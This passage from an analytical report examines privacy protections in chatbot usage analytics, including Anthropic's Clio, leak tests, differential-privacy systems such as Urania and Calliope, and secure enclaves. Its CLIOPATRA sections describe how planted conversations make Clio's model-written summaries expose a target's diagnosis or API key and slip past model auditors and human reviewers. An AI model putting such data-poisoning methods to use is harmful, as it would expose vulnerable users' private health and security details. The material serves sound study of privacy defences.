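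The test that found no leaks in cluster descriptions reportedly used 5,000 conversations, but it checked far fewer descriptions because each cluster has only one. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many clusters there were. If each contained 100 conversations, as they assume when estimating costs, there would have been 50. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. Their list of runs instead gives a sample of 25,000 conversations for this test, which would mean 250 descriptions and lower the limit to about 1.2%.

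Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because a formal privacy standard like k-anonymity is hard to check in written summaries. K-anonymity requires every record in a dataset to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. In a table of ages and postcodes, a program can check this by counting matching records. Two sentences about two people's problems rarely match word for word, so there is nothing simple to count. But tests only cover the kinds of failure that the testers tried.

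### How several safeguards can fail together

Several imperfect safeguards can together give strong protection if they fail in different cases. Suppose each of Clio's three safeguards that depend on a language model misses a certain kind of private detail 10% of the time. All three would miss it about once in 1,000 cases if their failures were unrelated, but once in ten, no better than a single safeguard, if they always failed in the same cases.

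Similar models with similar instructions are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose a 71-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease asks Claude about her hallucinations. The model that writes the short answer leaves out her name but may keep her age, sex and illness because they aren't names. The model that describes the cluster might keep them for the same reason. The auditing model might then approve the description because many people are 71 and many have Parkinson's. A neighbour who knows her age and has heard about the hallucinations might still recognise her.

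Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private information could leak if failures are correlated across stages. They plan to keep updating Clio with the latest Claude models, which should improve each safeguard but would not make the safeguards more independent, because they would still share any blind spots in the new models.

### Secrets planted in invented conversations

A simple way to test for leaks is to plant secrets in the data and check whether they appear in the summaries. Mehta (2026) did this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 invented conversations on 24 topics. Many of them contained canaries, which are made-up strings such as email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases. A canary that appeared word for word in a published summary counted as a leak.

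The program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each one by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because each of these clusters contained about 35 canaries, and its summary usually exposed just one. Publishing such summaries would therefore be unsafe, even though the risk for any one person is closer to 2.8%.

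Mehta then added two simple defences. The program dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations, and it removed text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US postcode or a canary. After this, no canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Removing suspicious text probably accounted for most of the reduction in leaks, though Mehta did not test the two defences separately. In the first run, all but two of the clusters with canaries leaked. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 that remained would still have leaked if the suspicious text had not been removed. The clusters that the program dropped had contained only about 7% of the canaries.

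The result also makes the defences look somewhat better than they are, because the filter included patterns designed to match the canaries. As Mehta points out, a filter like this would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup". A minimum of 25 conversations also doesn't guarantee 25 different people.

The 96.2% figure doesn't apply to Clio, which doesn't quote conversations. CanaryBench is better evidence against showing a few real examples from each cluster, a shortcut that a company building its own version might take.

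### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an attacker wants to learn a particular person's diagnosis. The attacker adds their own conversations to the data that Clio analyses, which can cause a summary to reveal the diagnosis. The researchers published the attack, called CLIOPATRA, in March 2026 and revised the paper in October.

The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with invented patients. The main experiment covered 100 patients, and the researchers mixed each patient's conversation with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat dataset. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases.

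Some diagnoses are easy to guess from a symptom, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 guess without any summaries. It was right 22% of the time, compared with 39% for the attacker that had summaries from a copy of Clio that used Claude models. But in many of those cases, the attacker had found nothing in the summaries and was guessing too.

A more cautious version of the attack named a disease only when it found one in a summary that matched the patient. With Claude models, it gave no answer for 83 of the 100 patients, and it was right about all of the other 17. Guessing alone would have been right for only four of those 17.

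The cautious version succeeds less often but is more worrying, because someone who knows which answers are reliable could use them for blackmail or to deny a person a job. Answers that are right 39% of the time, with no way to tell which ones, are little more than rumours. However, getting all 17 answers right doesn't prove that the cautious version is never wrong, since a method that is right 96% of the time would have about an even chance of doing the same.

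The results depended heavily on which models the copy of Clio used:

| Models in the copy of Clio | Correct diagnoses, including guesses | Patients for whom the cautious version gave an answer | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

The revised paper's claim that the attack works on "up to 65%" of medical chats seems to come from the table's figure for the cautious version with Qwen, an open model family that Anthropic does not use in Clio. The corresponding figure for Claude is 17%. The change from 39% to 65% also doesn't show that the attack has improved, because the 39% includes guesses and comes from a different family of models.

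The attack's advantage over guessing also depends on how good the guesser is. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guessing model an example of each disease, its accuracy rose from 22% to 36%. A simpler version of the attack, which falls back on the same guesses, improved from 34% to 44% with Claude models, so its advantage shrank from 12 percentage points to 8. The cautious version does not depend on guesses, so a better guesser does not weaken it in the same way.

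### Why the safeguards missed the diagnoses

Many diagnoses had already survived the first safeguard without interference from the attacker. Claude's short answers kept the disease in 49% of the invented patients' conversations, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only 1.5% of short answers, but their sample covered every kind of conversation, and their scale measured whether a text could identify someone, so an illness without a name attached would often not have counted as private.

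The final audit did not catch these leaks either. Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 summaries from which the attacker had recovered a diagnosis, and had models grade them on Anthropic's privacy scale. None received a 1 or 2, the scores that would have removed it from the results, and more than half received a 5. The models' stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender were common details, and that the illnesses were generic. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every copy of Clio did not help.

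This weakens Anthropic's 2024 result, because the same kind of audit produced it. An auditing model that approves 163 leaking summaries could also have missed a few leaks among 5,000 conversations. The 98% accuracy figure does not rule this out, because the invented details in that test included obvious identifiers such as names and addresses. It is still quite likely that leaks from ordinary conversations are rare, since most descriptions cover dozens of people and nobody is trying to single one of them out.

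Anthropic's instructions to its models do not list age, gender or illness as private details, so it is debatable whether they should count as private information. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's broader promise to preserve privacy covers them. They also ran a smaller experiment on API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access online services. The attacker recovered the key from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. Each key had 24 random characters, so guessing could not explain the result. However, the invented users had asked for their keys to appear exactly as written, which may have made the first summary more likely to include them.

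Fixed categories should be much harder to exploit in this way, because a yes or no answer cannot contain a diagnosis or a key. Annamalai and colleagues argue that comparable systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also have weaknesses, but they did not attack those systems. They accept that extracting free text from OpenAI's system is unlikely, since its classifiers choose from fixed labels. But some of those classifiers have hundreds of labels, and a rare combination of labels could still identify one person.

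### Larger samples expose fewer people

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. In a further experiment, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, and the copy of Clio used Claude models:

| Conversations analysed | Patients whose diagnosis the cautious version recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The 2% is a share of the people the attacker targeted, not of all users. It is a rough estimate because it represents two of the 100 invented patients. Annamalai and colleagues did not test larger samples, although Anthropic has run Clio on a million conversations or more. The rate might fall further at that size, but the researchers expect a few people would remain exposed.

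They consider even a few leaks a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect everyone, including people with unusual lives. This standard is reasonable for medical information, since a patient whose diagnosis leaks is not helped by the safety of 98 others.

A hospital or a start-up might run a copy of Clio on only a few thousand conversations, and the attack works far better on samples that small. An organisation that chose Kura, the open-source version, because it resembles Clio could easily end up with even weaker protection, since Kura's documented example leaves out two of Clio's safeguards.

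All these rates come from invented conversations that are probably easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers told the model that wrote them to put the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history in one short message. Some real people write like this, as examples from WildChat show, but many would leave out their age or mention an old illness ten messages later.

### The audit by Imperial College London

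In August 2026, Anthropic published results from three Clio studies it had run for outside researchers, each on about 250,000 conversations. Before publication, it gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. The specialists also received $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

Anthropic reports that the specialists could not identify anyone. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description contained phrases specific to that project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since the project had many unrelated users and the link did not reveal who any of them were.

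The finding still shows that distinctive wording can pass through every layer of Clio and a manual review by staff. This could matter a lot for a company's internal tool, though it matters little for a popular one. Anthropic thinks a leak involving an internal tool is very unlikely, partly because the studies left out its business customers. It plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the specialists' method on future results before publishing them.

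The audit followed a threat model, a document that sets out which harms a system should prevent and what an attacker can do. Anthropic's lists four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | Showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | Inferring that someone has a serious medical condition |
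| Learning something about a small group | Exposing members of one local religious congregation |
| Linking an organisation to a private activity | Finding a company's unannounced product plans |

An attacker can cause harm without narrowing a cluster down to one person. Anthropic gives the example of narrowing it to 20 people, which would matter much less if the cluster were about swimming than if it were about ending a relationship.

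The imagined attacker is a competent person who will use any public source. Anthropic based this attacker on the "motivated intruder" in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. It also assumes that the attacker has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works, including prompts much like the published ones. These demanding assumptions make the audit a better test than one that relied on keeping the method secret. But the threat model does not cover Anthropic's internal use of Clio, so the audit provides little evidence about what a curious employee could learn.

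Under these definitions, recovering a patient's diagnosis would clearly be a harm, which largely settles whether illnesses count as private. The remaining disagreement is over whether an attacker could plant conversations in the real system.

### Could an attacker do this to real users?

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be included in a random sample from a very large amount of traffic, form a cluster of at least the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review.

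Random sampling is probably the strongest of these obstacles, because it also protects the target. If a study includes one conversation in 100, there is a 99% chance that it leaves out the one the attacker wants, whatever the attacker plants. The experiments by Annamalai and colleagues, by contrast, always included the target's conversation.

Their paper answers several of the other objections. They argue that creating enough accounts is realistic, because Anthropic has itself used Clio to find networks of automated accounts. They also argue that an attacker could make up for sampling by planting more conversations. This would lower the average success rate, but an attacker using the cautious version of the attack would still be able to tell when it had worked. The researchers tested only part of this argument, checking that a larger number of planted conversations still ended up in the same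 cluster as some of the targets. They did not run the whole attack on a random sample.

The researchers also built a version whose summaries were meant to look harmless to human reviewers. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it recovered 25% of diagnoses, compared with 26% for the ordinary version. About 15% of these summaries still contained an age, a gender or a symptom, so a careful reviewer might catch some of them, but the researchers do not report showing them to reviewers.

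The attacker also has to see the results. In March, the researchers suggested that an outsider might need an employee's help if Anthropic kept the summaries to itself. Anthropic now publishes the clusters from some studies, so anyone can read those.

The Imperial College audit could not test any of this, because the specialists received finished clusters and could not add conversations beforehand. The audit is still good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify people from those three sets of results. CLIOPATRA is good evidence that Clio's design can fail when someone interferes with the data, but it does not show how often such an attack would succeed against Anthropic's own system.

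For most Claude users, the risk from published summaries is probably very small. It is greater for people, such as politicians or those hiding from a violent former partner, whose enemies know a lot about them and would spend months on an attack. Anthropic could measure that risk without endangering anyone by inviting outside researchers to create accounts for invented patients, plant conversations among real traffic before a study begins, and see whether any of the invented diagnoses appear in the results.

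## What would a mathematical privacy guarantee cost?

A mathematical guarantee would have little effect on safety staff's counts of common problems, but it would make rare problems that nobody has named much harder to find. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one record, or one person's records, can change a published result. It does not rely on a model to recognise private details, the step at which Clio's safeguards failed in the attack by Annamalai and colleagues.

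### What differential privacy promises

Imagine two collections of conversations that are identical except that only one includes Priya's conversation about her lease. A differentially private system adds randomness to its results, so that any given result is about equally likely from either collection. Someone who reads the result can therefore learn very little about her conversation. Formally, for any two collections *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*:

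Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here *M* is the system, and ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a summary would have a 0.1% chance of mentioning a dispute like Priya's if her conversation were left out. The table shows how much including her conversation could raise that chance, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance |
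|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | No useful limit |

The other term, δ (delta), adds a small amount to the allowed probability, often one in a million. It matters when results can contain words from the conversations. If only Priya mentions Saltmarsh Loaves, the name has zero chance of appearing without her conversation, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. With her conversation included, the chance of the name appearing can be at most δ.

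These limits hold whatever the other conversations contain and whatever an attacker already knows, even if someone planted 50 conversations next to Priya's.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a developer wants to publish the number of conversations about commercial leases. It can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and this density:

*p*(*x*) = e^(−|*x*|/*b*) / 2*b*, where *b* = Δ/ε

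Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person can change the true count. A change of Δ in the true count alters the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires. The typical error (standard deviation) is √2 × *b*.

With ε at 1 and one conversation per person, the typical error is about 1.4. If each person may contribute up to 50 conversations, it rises to about 71. The size of the noise does not depend on the true count, so small counts suffer most:

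| True count | Typical error with one conversation each | Typical error with up to 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% of the count | 0.7% of the count |
| 20 | 7% of the count | 354% of the count |

A count of 10,000 is useful in both cases, while a count of 20 is useful only in the first.

Each additional analysis of the same conversations weakens the guarantee. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that the privacy losses add up, so ten analyses with ε at 1 each could bring the total to 10. This would be awkward for Anthropic's teams, who revise their questions many times, and testing the wording on public conversations would only partly solve the problem.

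### Why text is harder to protect

One more conversation changes a count by a known amount, but it could completely change a cluster's title. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that adding noise to a number doesn't protect the words beside it. The line "Whitby bakers disputing a rent rise: about 60 conversations" could expose Priya no matter how inaccurate the 60 is.

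Even a technical setting can leak information if the system derives it from private data. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that sets a cap at the 83rd percentile of the number of topics each person's data covers. An attacker supplies 99 entries, 82 covering one topic and 17 covering two. Alice's is the 100th entry and determines the cap, which therefore reveals whether her data covers a second, embarrassing topic.

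A system that publishes text therefore has to protect every step that uses the conversations. It can use labels chosen in advance or build labels from words that many conversations share.

### How Urania writes summaries from keywords

Google researchers took the second approach in *Urania*, published in June 2025. The system works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and a program turns the summary into an embedding.
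2. A differentially private form of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a minimum.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
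5. A model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

Priya's conversation might contribute "contracts" and "small business". The model in the last step never receives her conversation or a summary of it, so its mistakes cannot weaken the guarantee. The list of 200 keywords also needs protection, so the researchers took it either from public conversations or from a private selection that drops words found in few conversations.

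Because of the noise, an empty cluster can pass the size check. Urania then gives it random keywords and describes a topic that may not have come up in any conversation.

The strength of the design's protection depends on ε, and a private detail that appears in many conversations could still become a keyword. Knop and Liu therefore overstate the protection when they write that the design makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data, even if someone tries to manipulate it with hidden instructions.

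### What Urania loses, and what it protects

The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They treated the simplified Clio's topics as correct and measured how many of them Urania also found. Each value of ε below is the total for the clustering, the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
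|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. The researchers call the strongest setting (ε = 5) "high privacy", although it still allows a 148-fold change in probability.

Between the first two private settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is a serious problem for a safety team, which would not know where to look for the missing conversations.

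A language model judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the summaries are useful, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored each summary separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers acknowledge that people might notice such losses more readily than a model.

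They also tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive health conversation was among 100 invented ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu describe Urania's protection as significantly stronger, but each score comes from 200 runs and has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

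The test also used an ε of 21, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of more than a billion. At that setting the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, and any protection probably came from the vague keywords. The test did not cover attackers who plant conversations. The argument for Urania therefore depends on its formal guarantee at low values of ε, where its summaries are least informative.

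### One conversation or one person

Urania's guarantee covers adding or removing one conversation. If Priya had 50 conversations about her dispute, removing all of them would mean applying the formula 50 times, which multiplies ε by 50. An ε of 0.1 would become 5, and an ε of 5 would become 250. Her conversations could also shift the cluster centres and add keywords to several clusters. The researchers left protecting whole users to future work.

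The standard solution is to cap each person's total contribution. Razeghi adds up everything that a user contributes to a fixed list of concepts, then scales it down if the total exceeds a limit *B*:

capped contribution = *B* × *z* / max(*B*, total of *z*)

Here *z* lists the user's contribution to each concept. With a limit of 5, each of Priya's 50 conversations would count as a tenth of a conversation. When ε is 1, the typical error in a count would be about 7, no matter how often she used the chatbot.

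Using a fixed list of concepts makes results comparable from month to month, but the analysis will miss any concept that isn't on the list. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews of restaurants and beauty products, so its performance on chatbot conversations is unknown.

A cap on conversations per person would also hide some of the people a safety team most needs to study, such as the small group of very emotional users in the research by OpenAI and MIT. If someone had 200 increasingly distressed conversations in a month, a limit of 5 would remove most of the evidence.

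### Finding topics without clusters

Google's newer system, Calliope, avoids the private clustering that caused many of Urania's losses. In *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and discards rare keywords. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords, and the system assigns each conversation to a topic. It repeats this process within each topic to find subtopics.

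Cohen and colleagues compared the two systems with ε at 0.1, 1 and 10. At the lower values, Urania's results deteriorated rapidly, while Calliope's topics mainly became broader. Calliope's descriptions also made it easier for a judge to match conversations to the right topic. It did this with half of Urania's privacy budget, because the stated ε covered all of Calliope, while Urania used that amount for clustering and again for keywords. But the test data consisted of short requests, tweets, film reviews and news articles, and long chatbot conversations may be harder.

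Calliope costs more than Urania because a model has to process each item several times. On a dataset of over a million short requests, a Calliope run cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. A large developer could easily afford either.

More seriously, if privacy is so strict that no keyword survives, Calliope's model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics may look sensible but contain nothing learned from users, so anyone relying on them should also check how many keywords survived. Like Urania's, Calliope's guarantee covers a single document rather than a whole person.

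### Keeping the developer out with secure hardware

Differential privacy protects the published results, but the developer can still read the original conversations. Google's other approach processes private data in a secure enclave, a protected part of a server that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. Even the company operating the server should be unable to read the data.

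*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes such a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. The system uses transcripts only from people who have turned on "Improve for everyone". The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. A key service, itself inside an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, then assigns the transcript to a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and Google receives only noisy totals.

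Google published the code and keeps a public log of approved programs, so outsiders can check that the servers run what Google says they run. Developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the guarantee, because the noise protects the totals whatever the question is. They could ask whether users seem frustrated, or have the model grade the app's summaries.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as user-level, with ε at 1. In the more cautious technical paper, Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects one upload from a device, so it covers a whole user only if all of that user's data arrives in a single upload. They plan to let the system combine uploads from the same person before it adds noise.

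The hardware has weaknesses too. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer does not conspire with Google, and their system does not prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as a program's timing. Tandon acknowledged known attacks on current hardware in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (June 2026). Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design that adds cryptographic protection, so privacy depends less on any single party.

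The two approaches deal with mostly different threats:

| Threat | Differential privacy | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| A reader infers a private fact from published results | Limits it if ε is small | Does not help |
| An attacker plants conversations to expose someone | Limits it if ε is small | Does not help |
| An employee reads the original data | Does not help | Prevents it if the hardware is sound |
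| The company uses the data for another purpose | Does not help | Prevents it for data encrypted on the device |

A chatbot company would gain less from an enclave than Recorder does. Recorder's transcripts start on the user's phone, but conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are already on the company's servers. Analysing them in an enclave would keep analysts from reading the text, but it would not protect the stored originals.

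### Rare harms disappear first

Tandon illustrates the effect on rare events with an invented category, "alien encounter", which the system withholds because too few people mention it. For a safety team, the withheld category might be a new way of getting help with a poison.

The rule *Urania* gives for selecting keywords shows how strict this can be. If each conversation contributes up to five keywords and δ is one in a million, a keyword's noisy count has to exceed:

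- 8 when ε is 10
- 66 when ε is 1
- 541 when ε is 0.1

The failure in the earlier example occurs about 30 times in a million conversations. Even if the model chose the same keyword every time, that keyword would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of passing when ε is 1. It would almost certainly pass when ε is 10, but the privacy guarantee would then be very weak.

A better algorithm can't fully resolve this conflict. Some harms are serious enough that a single case matters, but a system that reliably reported a single conversation would break the guarantee by definition. Clio can't reliably find single cases either, so the main additional loss would be problems with dozens or hundreds of cases, which Clio might have found.

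Secure enclaves add a practical limit. According to Tandon, Google's system processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, which would contain only three cases of the same failure. The system also uses a small model, which may miss some of those cases. Google hopes to use faster chips and larger models.

### Common harms survive

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the noise does not grow with the number of conversations. The failure that occurs 30 times in a million conversations would occur about 300 times in ten million, well above the threshold of 66. At Clio's 2024 prices, answering one question about ten million conversations would cost less than $10,000.

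The noise would hardly affect counts of more common harms. If 0.15% of a million users showed signs of emotional reliance and each user counted once, the total would be 1,500, and the noise would typically change it by 1.4. A 10% rise would be obvious. The classifier's false alarms would be a far larger source of error than the noise.

A rare harm can still appear in the published results if staff name it in advance. Cheu and colleagues offer one method for categories that analysts specify and another for categories that the system discovers in the data. Only the second method has to hide rare categories, because the name of a specified category reveals nothing about users. A developer could therefore publish a count of 20 for a known harm, with a typical error of 1.4, if each person is counted only once.

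Differential privacy interferes most with finding rare harms that nobody has thought to name, which is also the main reason to use a tool like Clio. Developers could reasonably use differential privacy for published statistics and for tracking known harms, where it takes away little useful information. To look for new and rare harms, they would still need a less private search under tight access controls, and they should not describe that search as having the same guarantee.

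## Whose conversations are analysed, and who may see the results?

Published usage studies mostly cover people who use a chatbot through their own accounts, with much less on the work AI agents do inside companies. Readers of these studies see only totals and general descriptions. When the developer is looking for abuse, a few of its staff can see much more. A court can also order the developer to hand over the conversations themselves.

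### Who is in the sample

All the results Tamkin and colleagues published came from people on Claude's Free and Pro plans. They left out business customers, meaning companies on the Team and Enterprise plans and anyone using the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude. They said they did this to study individual use. Anthropic kept these exclusions in its 2026 project with outside researchers, which covered the Free, Pro and Max plans.

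In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues past conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Anthropic likewise took programming sessions for the 2026 project only from consumers who had opted in. It mentions no such condition for ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so a Clio study may still include chats from someone who has refused to let Anthropic train on them.

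A consent rule respects people's wishes, but it can bias the results because those who refuse may talk about different things. Suppose half of all users refuse, many of them because they discuss patients or legal clients, and a model makes up facts in 3% of their conversations but 1% of everyone else's. If both halves use the model equally often, the true rate is 2%, but the developer will measure about 1% even with a larger sample of the conversations it is allowed to analyse.

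### What the samples miss inside companies

Anthropic has sometimes studied business use. In September 2025, its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, included API customers. The figures below come from a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Το εισόδημα καθορίζει την υιοθέτηση της ΑΙ, βαθαίνοντας το οικονομικό χάσμα* (2025). Automation means the user hands a task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude.

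| Share of use | Consumers | Businesses using the API |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 36% | 44% |
| Education | 12% | 4% |
| Arts and entertainment | 8% | 5% |
| Automation | 49% | 77% |

Automation matters most for safety. A consumer usually reads Claude's reply and can object to it, as Priya did when she found no clause 14 in her lease, but a company's software may pass the reply to another program without anyone reading it. Suppose a wholesaler has Claude check invoices overnight, and Claude approves one after inventing a purchase order to match it. Nobody would be there to object, and a study of consumer accounts would not include the conversation. If Claude also had permission to send payments, the mistake could cost far more than a bad answer in a chat.

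The exclusion can also distort trends. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, coding work continued to move from Claude.ai to the API between November 2025 and February 2026. A drop in coding mistakes on Claude.ai during those months could mean that the model improved or that the harder work moved out of the sample.

Claude Code offers a partial view of agents at work. A 2026 Anthropic study of agents, described in the newsletter Latent Space, drew on API use. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from about 25 minutes in September to over 45 minutes in January. Unlike ordinary chats, Claude Code sessions also let staff check a model's labels against automatic records of what happened. In another study, Anthropic had a model label each session by the kind of work it involved, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing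 or changing code did show code changes. Staff could make this comparison without reading a transcript, though it doesn't show whether the code was any good.

Studying business use is technically possible, since Anthropic already runs Clio on some API traffic to look for abuse. Anthropic does not share those results outside the company.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses two versions of Clio with very different protections. The table shows how Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024.

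| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Privacy audit of the descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results linked to accounts | No | Yes |
| API customers | Left out of the published studies | Some included |
| Who sees the results | Staff and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |

According to Anthropic's November 2025 help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff could still trace safety results to individual accounts. Anthropic excludes some customers even from these safety analyses, such as trusted organisations with a zero-retention agreement, under which it does not keep their data.

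The argument for weaker protections is that stronger ones would make abuse harder to find. Requiring a minimum number of accounts would hide three people working together on a poison. A privacy audit might remove the name of the company a fraudster is impersonating. A description of a spam network is of little use if staff can't tell which accounts to close. Clio can also reduce how many conversations staff have to read.

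This is a good argument for letting a few investigators trace accounts, but it does not justify giving the same access to someone studying how people use Claude for homework. Anthropic does not give such researchers that access, but the restriction depends on internal rules. Clio processes conversations in a restricted environment where a few authorised employees can open individual records, while other staff receive only the clusters.

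When a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company also shares the aggregated results with its safeguards team, which enforces those rules, as standard practice. A study of how people seek advice could therefore lead to an investigation, even though the research results do not identify any account.

### Consent, surveillance and expanding use

Anthropic relies on its terms and privacy policy, which allow it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. Most people who accept such terms have probably not read them. Priya might be glad that her conversation helped reveal a problem with invented lease clauses, but nobody asked her. Her landlord had even less say, because she pasted his letter into Claude without his knowledge.

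Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could be misused in ways that harm privacy or civil liberties, and that some users may find it invasive. The civil society experts they consulted also asked about government access to the data. Anthropic's safeguards include strict access controls and limits on how long it keeps data. The company also published Clio's design.

These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders have had little chance to check them. The Imperial College audit covered published results, not what employees can see. Secret or poorly explained monitoring could also make the safety data worse. If people fear that someone is watching, they may stop asking about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, and the developer would know less about how its model handles those conversations.

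Aggregated results can also harm a group without identifying anyone in it. If a study found that speakers of one language often asked how to avoid immigration checks, officials might treat all speakers of that language with suspicion. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this kind of risk. In its later threat model, Anthropic counts group-level findings as a privacy harm only if the group is so narrow that belonging to it exposes individuals, but it says study design and approval should address concerns about group privacy.

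Another worry is that a company may gradually use the same data for more purposes. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that one of Clio's protections was that it did not support analysis by geography. Nine months later, the Economic Index compared countries and US states, and found that people in Utah used Claude more per head than people in California. That finding is harmless, and Anthropic may have added the locations outside Clio, but a developer can remove a limit it set for itself.

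Anthropic's newer interview tool goes further by linking what people say about AI to how they use it. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of that person's Claude use. It may also share interview data with outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices people make during the session. Participants at least know they are taking part in research. But a summary of one person's conversations lacks the protection of being combined with many other people's, so participants' privacy depends heavily on how clearly Anthropic explains those choices.

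### How long to keep conversations

When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked people whether it could train on their chats. Their choice also affected how long Anthropic kept their conversations, since it said it would keep the data of those who agreed for five years and continue its existing 30-day retention period for everyone else.

Keeping conversations for longer helps a safety team investigate past behaviour. If staff discover in June that Claude is inventing lease clauses, they need conversations from March to find out whether it was doing so then. Old Clio results would help only if someone had looked for that problem at the time. But every extra month of storage leaves more conversations for a thief, a dishonest employee or a court to obtain.

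### When data counts as anonymous

European privacy law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, is updating its guidance on what counts as anonymous. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, data is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

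A stranger who obtained Priya's conversation without her name might be unable to identify her. OpenAI or Anthropic might easily link the same text to her if it still had the original and her account details. De-identified logs could therefore remain personal data for the company that made them, even if they were anonymous to someone else.

Anthropic aims for the data it releases to be anonymous, and checks it against three criteria in the EDPB draft:

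- **No isolation.** No combination of details is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference.** The data does not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

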